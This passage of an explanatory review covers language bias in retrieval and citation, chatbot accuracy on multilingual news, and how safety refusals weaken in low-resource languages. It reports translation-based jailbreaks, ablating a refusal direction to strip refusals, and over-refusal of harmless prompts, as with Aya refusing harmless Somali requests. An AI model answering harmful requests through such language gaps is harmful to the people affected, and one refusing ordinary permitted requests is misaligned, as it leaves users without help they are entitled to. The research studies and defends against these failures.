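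To remove these influences, they fitted a regression that predicts each score $s$ from six features of the language pair: the language's share of the top 50 results, the size of its collection, the length of its passages, how often it holds the correct passage, how many questions concern its region, and whether query and page share a language. The corrected score, DeLP (Debiased Language Preference), is what the prediction $\hat s$ leaves unexplained, plus the overall average $\mu$ to keep the scale familiar:

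$$\text{DeLP}(L_q,L_d)=s(L_q,L_d)-\hat s(L_q,L_d)+\mu$$

The table shows the scores before and after correction, averaged over three ranking models.

| Query language | Own language, before | English, before | Own language, after | English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 42.2 | 44.4 | 43.4 | 37.7 |
| Chinese | 45.8 | 45.4 | 50.6 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 45.5 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 38.7 |
| Portuguese | 39.8 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 40.6 |
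| French | 43.7 | 47.8 | 40.1 | 41.2 |
| Italian | 41.7 | 47.3 | 39.1 | 40.6 |
| Spanish | 41.3 | 47.4 | 38.2 | 40.7 |

Park and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the preference for English largely disappears and retrievers fundamentally favour pages in the query's language. The English lead shrank or reversed everywhere, but English pages still scored higher than pages in the user's own language for French, Italian and Spanish. Pages in the query's language ranked first among all eight page languages for only four of the eight query languages. One of those four is Portuguese, where the figure looks odd because the correction raised the score for Portuguese queries on Portuguese pages by 6.3 but lowered every other score for Portuguese pages by less than 0.1.

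The method may also overcorrect. The retriever's preference partly determines a language's share of the top 50 results, so subtracting the influence of that share can also subtract some of the preference being measured. English is also extreme on several features, and with only eight languages, a regression can't easily separate the effect of a page being in English from the effect of English having more of the evidence.

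### Right content and right language

A cleaner test gives every language the same evidence. Jang and colleagues did this in MLAIRE by building pools of passages that exist in several languages at once. The largest contains 488 passages in 122 language varieties. Each passage has a counterpart in every other language in its pool, so a preference for English can't be due to English having more correct passages.

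MLAIRE scores two abilities separately. For finding the right content, it uses nDCG, a standard measure that gives more credit to relevant results near the top, and it accepts any language version. For finding that content in the user's language, it uses the Language Preference Rate. Among all the versions of the correct passage, let $d_q^*$ be the one that the retriever scores highest for query $q$. The rate is the share of queries for which that version is in the query's language:

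$$\text{LPR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{language}(d_q^*)=\text{language}(q)\right]$$

Jang and colleagues also sort each top result into one of four outcomes, based on whether its content and language are right. For the Swahili question, a Swahili page on papaya leaves and malaria has both right. An English page on papaya leaves has the right content in the wrong language, a Swahili page on mosquito nets has the wrong content in the right language, and an English page on mosquito nets has both wrong.

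They tested 33 publicly available retrievers. These are some of the results for a pool in 12 languages, where choosing a version at random would give a Language Preference Rate of 8.3%:

| Retriever | Right content (nDCG) | Language Preference Rate |
|---|---|---|
| pplx-embed-v1-4b | 94.9 | 51.5% |
| llama-nemotron-embed-1b-v2 | 94.6 | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 92.4 | 76.5% |
| multilingual-e5-large | 69.9 | 99.9% |
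| BM25 (keyword matching) | 23.3 | 98.8% |

Retrievers that were better at finding the right content tended to be worse at returning it in the user's language, with correlations between −0.32 and −0.42 on the three pools. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since the llama-nemotron model did well on both. A retriever can also have a high Language Preference Rate and still often return the wrong content. BM25 had the highest rate on the 122-language pool, about 90%, but its top result had both the right content and the right language only half the time. In another 44% of cases, the top result was in the right language but had the wrong content.

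Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the query-language version first for 97% of Greek queries and 98% of Romanian ones, but for only 53% of English queries, the lowest of the 12 languages. This counts against the theory that retrievers generally favour English, because a model that strongly favoured English should show the reverse. When retrievers ranked another language first, it was often a related one or one from the same region. Some retrievers also favoured particular languages, as jina-colbert-v2 did with East Asian languages for many kinds of query.

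Training may explain some of these differences. Qwen3-Embedding and llama-nemotron were trained with cross-language pairs, while multilingual-e5 was trained with queries paired with passages in the same language. Jang and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because the models also differ in size, design and data. Still, the controlled pools are better evidence than the regression, and they suggest that language preference depends on the retriever. A result for one open model is weak evidence about the private search engine behind a commercial chatbot, and it doesn't settle how strongly a system should favour the user's language.

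### Searching in two languages at once

When a language has little coverage, chatbots often translate the question into English before searching. This reaches more evidence, but it can lose names and titles that would have matched the right page. Park and colleagues' remedy, DELTA, puts both languages into a single query, a method called query fusion.

A language model translates the question into English and adds the main subject's name in both languages, any aliases and a hint about the region. For the papaya question, the fused query might contain the English and Swahili wordings, "papaya" and "mpapai", and "East Africa". DELTA then repeats the wordings to control the balance between the two languages. It includes the original wording up to three times if the question seems tied to a particular culture, and otherwise includes the English wording twice and the original once. It does not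 change the retriever.

Park and colleagues tested this on questions in Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, German, Korean and Thai. Their score, character 3-gram recall, is the share of three-character sequences in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. Averaging their results over those seven languages gives:

| Answering model | Original question | English translation | Fused query |
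|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 48.6 | 58.8 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.7 | 52.8 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 58.0 |

Fusion scored 2.7 to 3.9 points higher than English translation alone. Most of the total improvement came from using English, which is unsurprising because the test's evidence is mostly in English Wikipedia. The original wording might well contribute more on questions about local news or rules, but nobody has tested DELTA on the open web.

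Out of 16,828 questions, the fused query found the correct passage for 1,235 that the English search had failed on, and half of those passages ranked fifth or higher. Fusion didn't help English speakers. Their two wordings are nearly identical, so fusion only makes the query longer, and Qwen3's score on English questions fell from 70.1 to 63.9. A system could avoid that loss by not fusing English questions.

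### Which source the model cites

Even when retrieval returns good pages in several languages, the model has to choose which to use and cite. *Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to isolate the effect of language on that choice.

The researchers started with 270 English questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each with a few relevant English documents that human annotators had collected. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a short report on each question and cited one document per sentence. The researchers kept a sentence only if at least two of three LLM judges picked the same document as its best support and a separate classifier also labeled that document as supporting the sentence. This left 792 sentences with a known correct citation.

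They then gave each sentence to six open models, along with the question and the documents, and asked for the number of the document to cite. In each trial they changed only the language of the correct document, using machine translation, and left the rest in English. The preference measure is the change in accuracy:

$$\Delta(L)=\text{accuracy with the correct document in }L-\text{accuracy with it in English}$$

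Accuracy fell for every model in all eight languages tested, and 47 of the 48 drops were statistically significant. The average drop was about 8 points for Spanish, 9 for French, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. Larger models did better, but even Llama-3.3 70B fell from 85.9% in English to 67.3% in Swahili. The drop tended to be largest when the correct document was in the middle of the list, where models already struggle to use information.

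Models sometimes favoured sources in the query language over English ones. Ki and colleagues also translated the questions and sentences, then compared four arrangements, with the correct document and the other documents each in English or in the query language. Accuracy was highest when the correct document was in the query language and the others were in English in 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Models seem to connect a sentence with a source more easily when both are in the same language, which for an English question means an English source.

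In their most troubling test, Ki and colleagues gave models two documents for each of 231 questions, one that answered the question and one on a related topic that didn't. Compared with when both documents were in English, models cited the relevant one less often when only it was in another language, and more often when only the irrelevant one was. So models sometimes cited an irrelevant English document over a relevant one in another language. They made similar trade-offs between relevance and language when the question wasn't in English.

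Users may get citations to the wrong page because the model reads some languages poorly, rather than because it prefers English. A model with weak Swahili, for example, will have trouble recognising that a Swahili page supports an English sentence. The steep drops in low-resource languages fit this explanation. Poor translation is a less likely cause, since the effect didn't meaningfully track translation quality.

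The language of the sources can affect the answer as well as the citation. Park and Lee translated all the retrieved passages into one language before giving them to the model. On Korean questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.9 with Korean passages and 26.5 with English ones. Some of this difference may come from replies in the wrong language, because the score counts matching characters and a correct answer in English would get almost no credit. Wrong-language replies were also a problem when Jang and colleagues tested a small model.

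### Six chatbots and the day's news

These experiments used open models and mostly Wikipedia. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested commercial systems on the live web in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). On each of 14 days in February 2026, they collected stories from six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. These services have their own journalists and don't just translate an English feed. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash turned the stories into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, each about a specific detail such as a figure, a place or a quotation. Six chatbots with web search then answered all 2,100 questions in the language of the story, giving 12,600 answers.

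| Chatbot | English | French | Arabic | Russian | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 94.9% | 97.7% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 96.9% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 98.0% | 95.7% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0% | 94.3% | 90.9% | 97.4% | 95.7% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 92.6% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 85.7% | 87.4% | 86.9% | 85.7% | 75.4% |
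| GPT-4o mini | 74.3% | 72.0% | 70.6% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 54.6% |
| Average | 91.3% | 88.9% | 89.2% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 79.3% |

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, puts the error rate at about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% in the other languages, excluding GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were all within about 2.4 points of English, so the chatbots were not generally worse in languages other than English.

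The 12-point difference between Hindi and English is unlikely to be due to chance. With 350 questions per language, the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points, even if the six chatbots' answers to each question are treated as a single answer. The differences between English and the other four languages are small and well within a margin of that size.

It is less clear what the 12 points measure, because the questions weren't matched. Each service's questions came from its own stories, and BBC Hindi carried more local, transport and education news, which chatbots handled worse in every region. Comparing stories on the same topic narrowed the Hindi gap but didn't close it. Suzgun and colleagues judge that language and indexing matter more than topic. They may be right, but two stories about education can still differ in how widely other outlets covered them, and many of the Hindi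 failures involved village incidents or remarks by little-known people.

The multiple-choice format also raises the chatbots' scores. On one later day, the researchers asked the questions both with and without answer options, and accuracy dropped from 87% with options to about 70% without them. For GPT-5 in Arabic, the drop was 32 points, though on only 25 questions. Accuracy in Arabic and English was nearly equal on multiple choice, but may therefore differ more on ordinary questions.

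Most of the errors, over 70%, began in retrieval. Three LLM judges sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight categories. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had found nothing sufficiently relevant, and in 32.7% it had found a source on the right topic that gave different details. Misreading the correct source accounted for only 3.3%. All three judges agreed on just over half of the cases, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the ranking of causes would stay the same even if many cases were misclassified.

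Two other results fit this account. Switching off web search reduced the chatbots' accuracy less in Hindi than in any other language, which suggests that search was contributing less in Hindi. Grok 4, which cited the BBC far more than its rivals, cited it only 2.1 times a day for the Hindi service, compared with 7.9 to 9.2 times a day for each of the other five. Three of the chatbots almost never cited the BBC in any language, probably because the BBC restricts AI companies' crawlers. They had to find the same details elsewhere, which is presumably harder for a local Hindi story than for a major American one.

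English Wikipedia was the most cited domain for Hindi questions, with 3.1% of citations against 2.2% for Aaj Tak, the most cited Hindi-language site. These figures exclude much of what the two Gemini models used, because their citations were redirect links that the researchers couldn't trace automatically.

Some of the Hindi errors came from English substitution, in which a chatbot answers a question about non-English events from an English source that reports different details. On 9 February the chatbots had to say, in Hindi, what percentage of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi story gave 7%. GPT-5 answered 10% and cited sagarsandesh.in, an English-language industry portal. English sources commonly give 10–12%.

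GPT-5 may have been right. The study counted its answer as an error because it disagreed with the BBC story, but the question didn't mention the BBC, and the two figures may count different groups of sailors or come from different years. Still, the answer would confuse someone who had just read the story and wanted to check it, and it didn't mention that other sources gave a different number. Other cases look worse. When Grok 4 was asked in French how much land a formerly enslaved Senegalese woman administered in Florida from 1813, it reasoned in English, cited no French source and gave 141 hectares, while BBC Afrique gave about 2.

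At most about 8% of Hindi answers in the study fit this pattern, since 20.7% of Hindi answers contained errors and sources with different details accounted for 38.5% of those errors. The true figure is probably lower, because that category also includes sources in any language that covered the wrong period or group. In French, the category accounted for nearly the same share of errors, 39.5%, but there were far fewer errors.

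Suzgun and colleagues list four possible reasons why chatbots turn to English sources: English outlets may dominate coverage of the events, the models may have learned a bias towards English, the search engines may rank English pages higher, or the chatbots may write their search queries in ways that favour English. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without access to the search systems. Peec AI found that ChatGPT often searches in English for non-English prompts, which makes the last explanation plausible for at least that product.

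Location could also have exaggerated the effect, since every question came from a server in the United States, where a search engine may return more English pages than it would in Delhi. Search Engine Land's *What multilingual regions reveal about the future of AI search* avoided this problem in an informal test that ran paired Catalan and Spanish queries from one home connection near Barcelona. When asked about the traditions of Sant Jordi, Catalonia's patron saint, Google's AI answer in Spanish relied mainly on two hotel chains, while the Catalan one cited the city council. A week later, the Spanish answer cited the council and Spain's state tourism site, and the Catalan one cited the regional government. Google also responded to a Catalan search for accountants ("gestories") by asking whether the user meant ice-cream shops ("gelateries"), so problems can arise before ranking begins. The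 test covered only five sets of queries, each run twice, and the article presents the results as proof that such differences occur, not as an estimate of how often. Because the sources changed so much within a week, some of the difference between the two languages may be ordinary variation between runs.

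## Refusals trained into the model

A chatbot may decline to answer even when it has retrieved good pages in the right language. Developers have done most of their safety tuning in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a review of 144 public safety datasets, 113 of them entirely in English. If the training carries over badly to other languages, a model that refuses a harmful request in English may help with it in Swahili. It may also refuse a harmless question in Swahili.

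### What models do with harmful requests in other languages

In 2023, research teams led by Zheng-Xin Yong and Yue Deng each reported that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages made models more likely to answer them. Yong's team showed this for GPT-4.

Small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still show the pattern clearly. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave three of them 572 harmful prompts in each of 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of the prompts in languages that account for more than 1% of Common Crawl pages. They refused 78.9% in languages with 0.1–1% of pages and 43.9% in six languages with less than 0.1%, including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. The drop from the top group to the bottom one was much smaller for Gemma-2-9B (from 94.5% to 70.3%) than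 for Qwen2.5-7B (from 85.6% to 28.8%).

A model that doesn't refuse a request doesn't necessarily help with it, though. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) put 100 harmful requests directly to four small open models, in English and in Somali, which has 15–20 million native speakers. An LLM judge sorted the answers into refusals, harmful help and "unclear" text, which was incoherent, off topic or in an unrelated language. The judge labelled none of the English answers unclear.

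| Model | English: refused | English: helped | Somali: refused | Somali: helped | Somali: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 30 |

The refusal gap ranges from −40 points for Gemma to −93 for Llama, and chance can't explain even the smallest. But harmful help rose by only 12 points for Llama and 10 for Gemma, didn't change for Qwen, and fell for Aya. Of the 30 Somali answers that counted as help, only nine were coherent passages of Somali, all from Gemma. Some of the others contained computer code, which might still be useful. Gemma was the best of the four at Somali, and a model probably has to write passable Somali before its Somali answers can do much harm.

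Dahir also tested 50 harmless Somali prompts. Gemma answered 32% of them helpfully, and none of the other three models did so for more than 2%. Aya refused 34% of the harmless prompts but only 5% of the harmful ones. These rates aren't exactly comparable because the two sets of prompts differ, but Aya's refusals in Somali clearly didn't depend on how harmful the prompts were.

Government testers found a much smaller gap in larger models. AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026) reports the results for English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual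 property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions.

People who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. An answer could be acceptable without being a refusal. The report gives average acceptability rates of 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, without identifying which model had which rate. Rates in most other languages were slightly lower than in English, and all were within about 10–15% of it. Japanese and Mandarin were among the languages with lower rates, so the gap also appears in high-resource languages.

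These averages are a poor guide to ordinary requests, because 251 of the 699 prompts in the full set were trick prompts. Both models handled those worst, especially outside English. On privacy, English did worse than several other languages, with an acceptability rate about 8% below the best language's for one model and 14% below for the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a single category. The testers ran each language only once for the reported results, so small differences between languages mean little.

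Commercial models are closer to what most people use, and some of them fail more often in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families on MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages. Despite its name, MultiJail includes plain requests, such as how to hot-wire a car. They asked each question ten times at each of up to four settings for the randomness of the model's wording, which gave 61 combinations of model and setting and about 1.9 million answers.

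Between 2.3% and 28.1% of answers were unsafe, depending on the model and setting. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as expected from the 2023 findings. Grok models gave the most unsafe answers in English (22.0%) and the fewest in Bengali (12.3%). Of the 61 combinations of model and setting, 22 had their highest failure rate in English.

That count overstates how widespread the reversal is. Sixteen of the 22 were Grok models and four were DeepSeek, with the same model counted again at each setting. DeepSeek gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time overall, so its reversal rests on few failures. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with another set of prompts, XSafety, the reversal appeared in 22 of 53 combinations, with eight fewer from Grok and eight more from GPT. Which models fail most in English therefore depends partly on the prompts.

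Grok's better record outside English doesn't come from failing to understand the prompts. Zhang and colleagues found incomprehension in only 2.2% of the Grok answers they checked, and correcting for it barely changed the results. A more plausible objection is that translating MultiJail's English prompts may make them sound less serious or less natural. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this explains the reversal, partly because the reversal also appears on XSafety. But XSafety also relies on translation, so its results don't rule out a translation effect.

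Developers publish safety results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, acknowledges that output quality varies by language. It reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. These are overall findings, and a model can score well overall while doing poorly in a language that makes up little of the test.

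### How far to trust the judge

Nearly all these figures depend on an LLM judge at some point. In the government exercise, the judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

In Japanese and Telugu, the LLM judge disagreed with the human verdicts at rates as large as the biggest gaps between languages. Vij and colleagues kept the judge's errors out of their results by using the human verdict whenever the two differed. They conclude that an LLM judge is a useful starting point but still needs human checking.

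The judge and the human reviewer disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model explained what the test would need and recommended consulting a professional. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the detail and tone seemed to encourage the test. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to refuse without a blunt no, so a judge that looks for one could undercount refusals in those languages.

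Other teams report better agreement, but their checks were easier or smaller. Dahir agreed with the judge on all 74 answers in a sample, but notes that most were standard refusals or obvious nonsense. The judge also declined to grade 34 of the 800 answers, 22 of them Somali, apparently because of its own safety training, and Dahir had to label all 34 by hand.

Zhang and colleagues had two people grade 300 answers, and the judge, GPT-5.2, matched their safe-or-unsafe verdicts 93–97% of the time. On Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, the judge scored 0.80–0.83 overall and 0.96 in English. Zhang and colleagues see no sign of a bias towards English, but the higher English score suggests that the judge was less reliable in other languages. Part of the gap may come from the human graders, who read most of those languages through Google Translate.

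### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model might answer a harmful request in Swahili because it doesn't detect the harm, or it might detect the harm and answer anyway. The two failures look the same to a user but need different fixes. In the first case the model needs to learn more Swahili, while in the second it only needs a stronger link between detecting harm and refusing.

Researchers try to tell these apart by looking at a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each of its layers computes as it reads a prompt. They average the activations for many harmful prompts, do the same for many harmless ones, and subtract. The result is a direction that points from "harmless" towards "harmful". If $\mu_H$ and $\mu_N$ are the two averages and $h(x)$ is the activation for a new prompt $x$, then

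$$v=\frac{\mu_H-\mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H-\mu_N\rVert},\qquad s(x)=h(x)\cdot v$$

The score $s(x)$ measures how far the prompt lies in the harmful direction. Researchers often call $v$ the refusal direction because changing it changes the model's behaviour. When Aziz and colleagues removed it from the activations in a middle layer, refusals of harmful prompts fell to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in Gemma and Llama.

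The researchers calculated $v$ from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the other 13. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This held even in some languages where the model seldom refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource ones.

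To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model refuses when the score exceeds 5. Harmful English prompts average 8 and harmless ones 2, so the model usually refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones. In Swahili the averages are 4 and 1. The two groups are still easy to tell apart, but most harmful prompts fall below 5 and get an answer. Aziz and colleagues found that adding more of $v$ to the activations restored many refusals, and that low-resource languages needed a larger amount, as this account predicts.

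Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They looked for groups of units, connected from layer to layer, that were active when a model refused harmful requests. Disabling these "safety pathways" in Llama-3.1-8B raised its rate of harmful answers on one test from 31% to 60%, whereas disabling the same number of random pathways raised it to only 34%. Before any pathways were disabled, safety was better in languages whose pathways overlapped more with the English ones. Miao and colleagues conclude that harmful requests in other languages often fail to reach the parts of the model that produce refusals.

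The evidence rules out a complete failure to recognise harm, but weak recognition could still explain many of the errors, because an 85% chance of ranking two prompts correctly allows for frequent mistakes. Aziz and colleagues also found prompts that the model still answered after they added the direction, and they accept that the model may need new learning for some languages.

Another weakness is their argument that the problem is specific to safety. They note that the models seldom refused harmless prompts in low-resource languages, and infer that the models were still answering them. That inference is risky. In Dahir's results for the same three models, Llama refused none of the harmless Somali prompts but gave a helpful answer to only 2% of them. Where the models failed to refuse in languages such as Khmer, some of their answers could have been similar nonsense, caused by poor command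 of the language.

### Whether one refusal direction serves every language

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, a 2025 study of 14 languages by Xinpeng Wang and others, found that a refusal direction calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts controlled refusals in all the other languages. This supports the idea that all languages share one refusal direction, which developers could strengthen once to protect users of every language. But Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the study, and the model tested was already bad at refusing harmful requests in it.

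Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the tests to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The unmodified model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut the rate to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

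Directions calculated from the weaker languages worked less well. On English prompts, removing the Belarusian direction raised the model's failures to 93%, nearly as much as removing the English direction did, but removing the Bashkir direction raised them only to 6%. This is probably because the model reacts similarly to harmful and harmless Bashkir prompts, so the difference between the two averages is mostly noise. Ivanova found that the two groups of prompts were far less distinct in Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba than in English, which supports the view that the model detects harm poorly in those languages.

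Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very weak refusals don't reliably control refusals in any language. The results for Tajik are less clear-cut, since removing its direction raised failures in Belarusian from 25% to 72%. The experiment also counts any response that isn't a refusal as compliance, so garbled Bashkir would be scored the same as harmful help. Still, it shows that a result from German and Thai can't be assumed to hold for Bashkir. A developer who strengthens refusals through English may give Belarusian speakers almost the full benefit and Tajik speakers only part of it.

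### Gaps that belong to particular prompts

A language's average refusal rate says little about any one request. To separate the influences, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the models are the students, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

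$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The model's general safety is $\theta_j$, and $\delta_{jL}$ is how much safer or less safe that model is in language $L$. The prompt's difficulty in English is $\beta_i$, and $\gamma_L$ is the extra difficulty that the language adds to every prompt. The prompt-specific gap, $\tau_{iL}$, is any further difficulty this prompt has in that language. The parameter $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

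For example, suppose that $\alpha$ is 1, $\delta$ is 0 and the model's safety exceeds a prompt's English difficulty by 2. The model responds safely 88% of the time in English. If Swahili adds a general difficulty of 0.5, the rate drops to 82%. If this prompt has a further gap of 1.5 in Swahili, the rate drops to 50%. A test that reports only the Swahili average would miss most of the drop for this prompt.

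The equation alone can't distinguish a difficult language from one with many difficult prompts. Zhang and colleagues therefore used as fixed points 40 prompts that behaved similarly in every language, and assumed that most other prompt-specific gaps were close to zero. In Javanese, 44% of the remaining prompts were harder than the language's general effect could explain. The figure was 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in the other seven languages.

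These prompt-specific gaps help predict the answers. Zhang and colleagues used the model to predict answers that weren't used to fit it, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The full model scored 0.94, and without the prompt-specific gaps it scored 0.89. Predicting from each language's average alone scored 0.53.

Large gaps were most common for weapons and for physical crimes such as theft. Some gaps came from faults in the test. For example, one translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", which is a harmless request. Native speakers rated 40 of 945 translations in Chinese, Thai and Bengali as poor or unintelligible. Bad translation explains some of the most extreme cases but only about 1% of the overall variation.

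Cultural differences may explain other gaps. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated prompts with very large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to US social security numbers or a request that sounded less threatening in their language. This sample is too small to show how often culture is the cause. The equation also locates a gap without identifying what happens inside the model. A prompt-specific gap could arise because the model fails to recognise harm in certain words or because it recognises the harm but fails to act on it.

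### What multilingual training achieves

Training a model on refusals in several languages can greatly reduce harmful answers. Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU, a set of harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They used direct preference optimisation to train two sizes of Llama 3.1 to prefer the refusal. They started from versions that other people had modified to stop refusing, so that any later refusals would come mainly from the new training. The table shows the share of test prompts that received a harmful answer. The "smaller" languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

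| Training languages | 8B model, all 12 | 8B model, smaller six | 70B model, all 12 | 70B model, smaller six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 59.4% | 59.0% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Six larger languages | 3.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| All 12 equally | 3.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

After training on English alone, the 70B model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian prompts and 13.5% of the Slovak ones. Training on all 12 languages cut these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%, though some of that improvement may come from having 12 times as many examples. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe equal training as the best choice for both models, but by their own figures it was the worst of the four for the 8B model.

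The 8B model did well with English-only training, but the table doesn't show that its share of answers in the user's own language dropped by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal to a Czech speaker counts as safe, even if that person can't read it. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which Krasnodębska and colleagues tested without extra training, gave harmful answers at most 2% of the time, but almost always refused with the same English sentence. The 70B Llama answered in the user's language nearly every time, whichever training it had. Neither the 8B nor the 70B model lost much general knowledge, with most test scores falling by less than 0.6 points.

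Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is harder to judge from these results. In RefusEU the preferred answer is always a refusal, so the training pairs never include a harmless question that the model should answer. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful prompts.

Aziz and colleagues subtract the refusal rate for harmless prompts from the rate for harmful ones, so a perfect model scores 100 and a model that refuses everything scores 0. Their three models started at about 34 in the six low-resource languages, refusing 43.9% of harmful prompts and 9.8% of harmless ones. AdaSteer, an existing method for adjusting activations, scored only 6.8 because it made the models refuse so many harmless prompts. CAST, another existing method, scored 33.6, no better than leaving the models alone.

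Their own method scored 54.5 without retraining the model. A small classifier, trained on 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, estimates whether a prompt is harmful. The system adds the refusal direction if the classifier flags the prompt and removes it if not. The method still makes many errors, but it shows that a model can refuse more harmful requests in a language without refusing everything.

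Miao and colleagues retrained only a model's safety pathways, which contain less than 1% of its parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers on one test fell from 40.1% to 2.1% in Bengali and from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili. Its score on multilingual mathematics problems barely changed. The researchers also left Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali out of Gemma's training, one at a time. Harmful answers in the omitted language still fell, from an average of 10.1% to 3.9% on the harder of two tests. Developers may therefore not need safety examples in every language, although Ivanova's results suggest that safety training transfers less to languages in which the model has little ability.

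### What changes when the model can search

All these experiments tested models without web search. Zhang and colleagues tested the same families of commercial models that the large search-connected chatbots use, so their results are the best guide to those chatbots. The Somali results are more relevant to cheap assistants built on small open models, which Dahir notes are already appearing in products for African users.

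Search changes what the model reads before it decides whether to refuse. If a chatbot retrieves English pages for a Swahili question, the English text might raise the harmfulness score towards its usual English range and restore the refusal. But a page that treats a dangerous procedure as routine might lower the score, and would also supply details the model didn't know. Tests on questions alone can't establish either effect.

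A consumer product's hidden instructions and moderation layer also affect what it refuses. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its website, claude.ai, improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. Such instructions may not work equally well in every language. Dahir gave all four models an English instruction to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", and they still refused far fewer Somali requests than English ones.

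Most people who ask a chatbot about their health aren't asking for anything harmful. The Swahili question about papaya-leaf tea, for instance, needs a correction, and refusal benchmarks don't measure whether a model gives one. Zhang and colleagues found that models which refuse one type of harmful request tend to refuse others, but this doesn't show that a model good at refusing is also good at correcting false beliefs.

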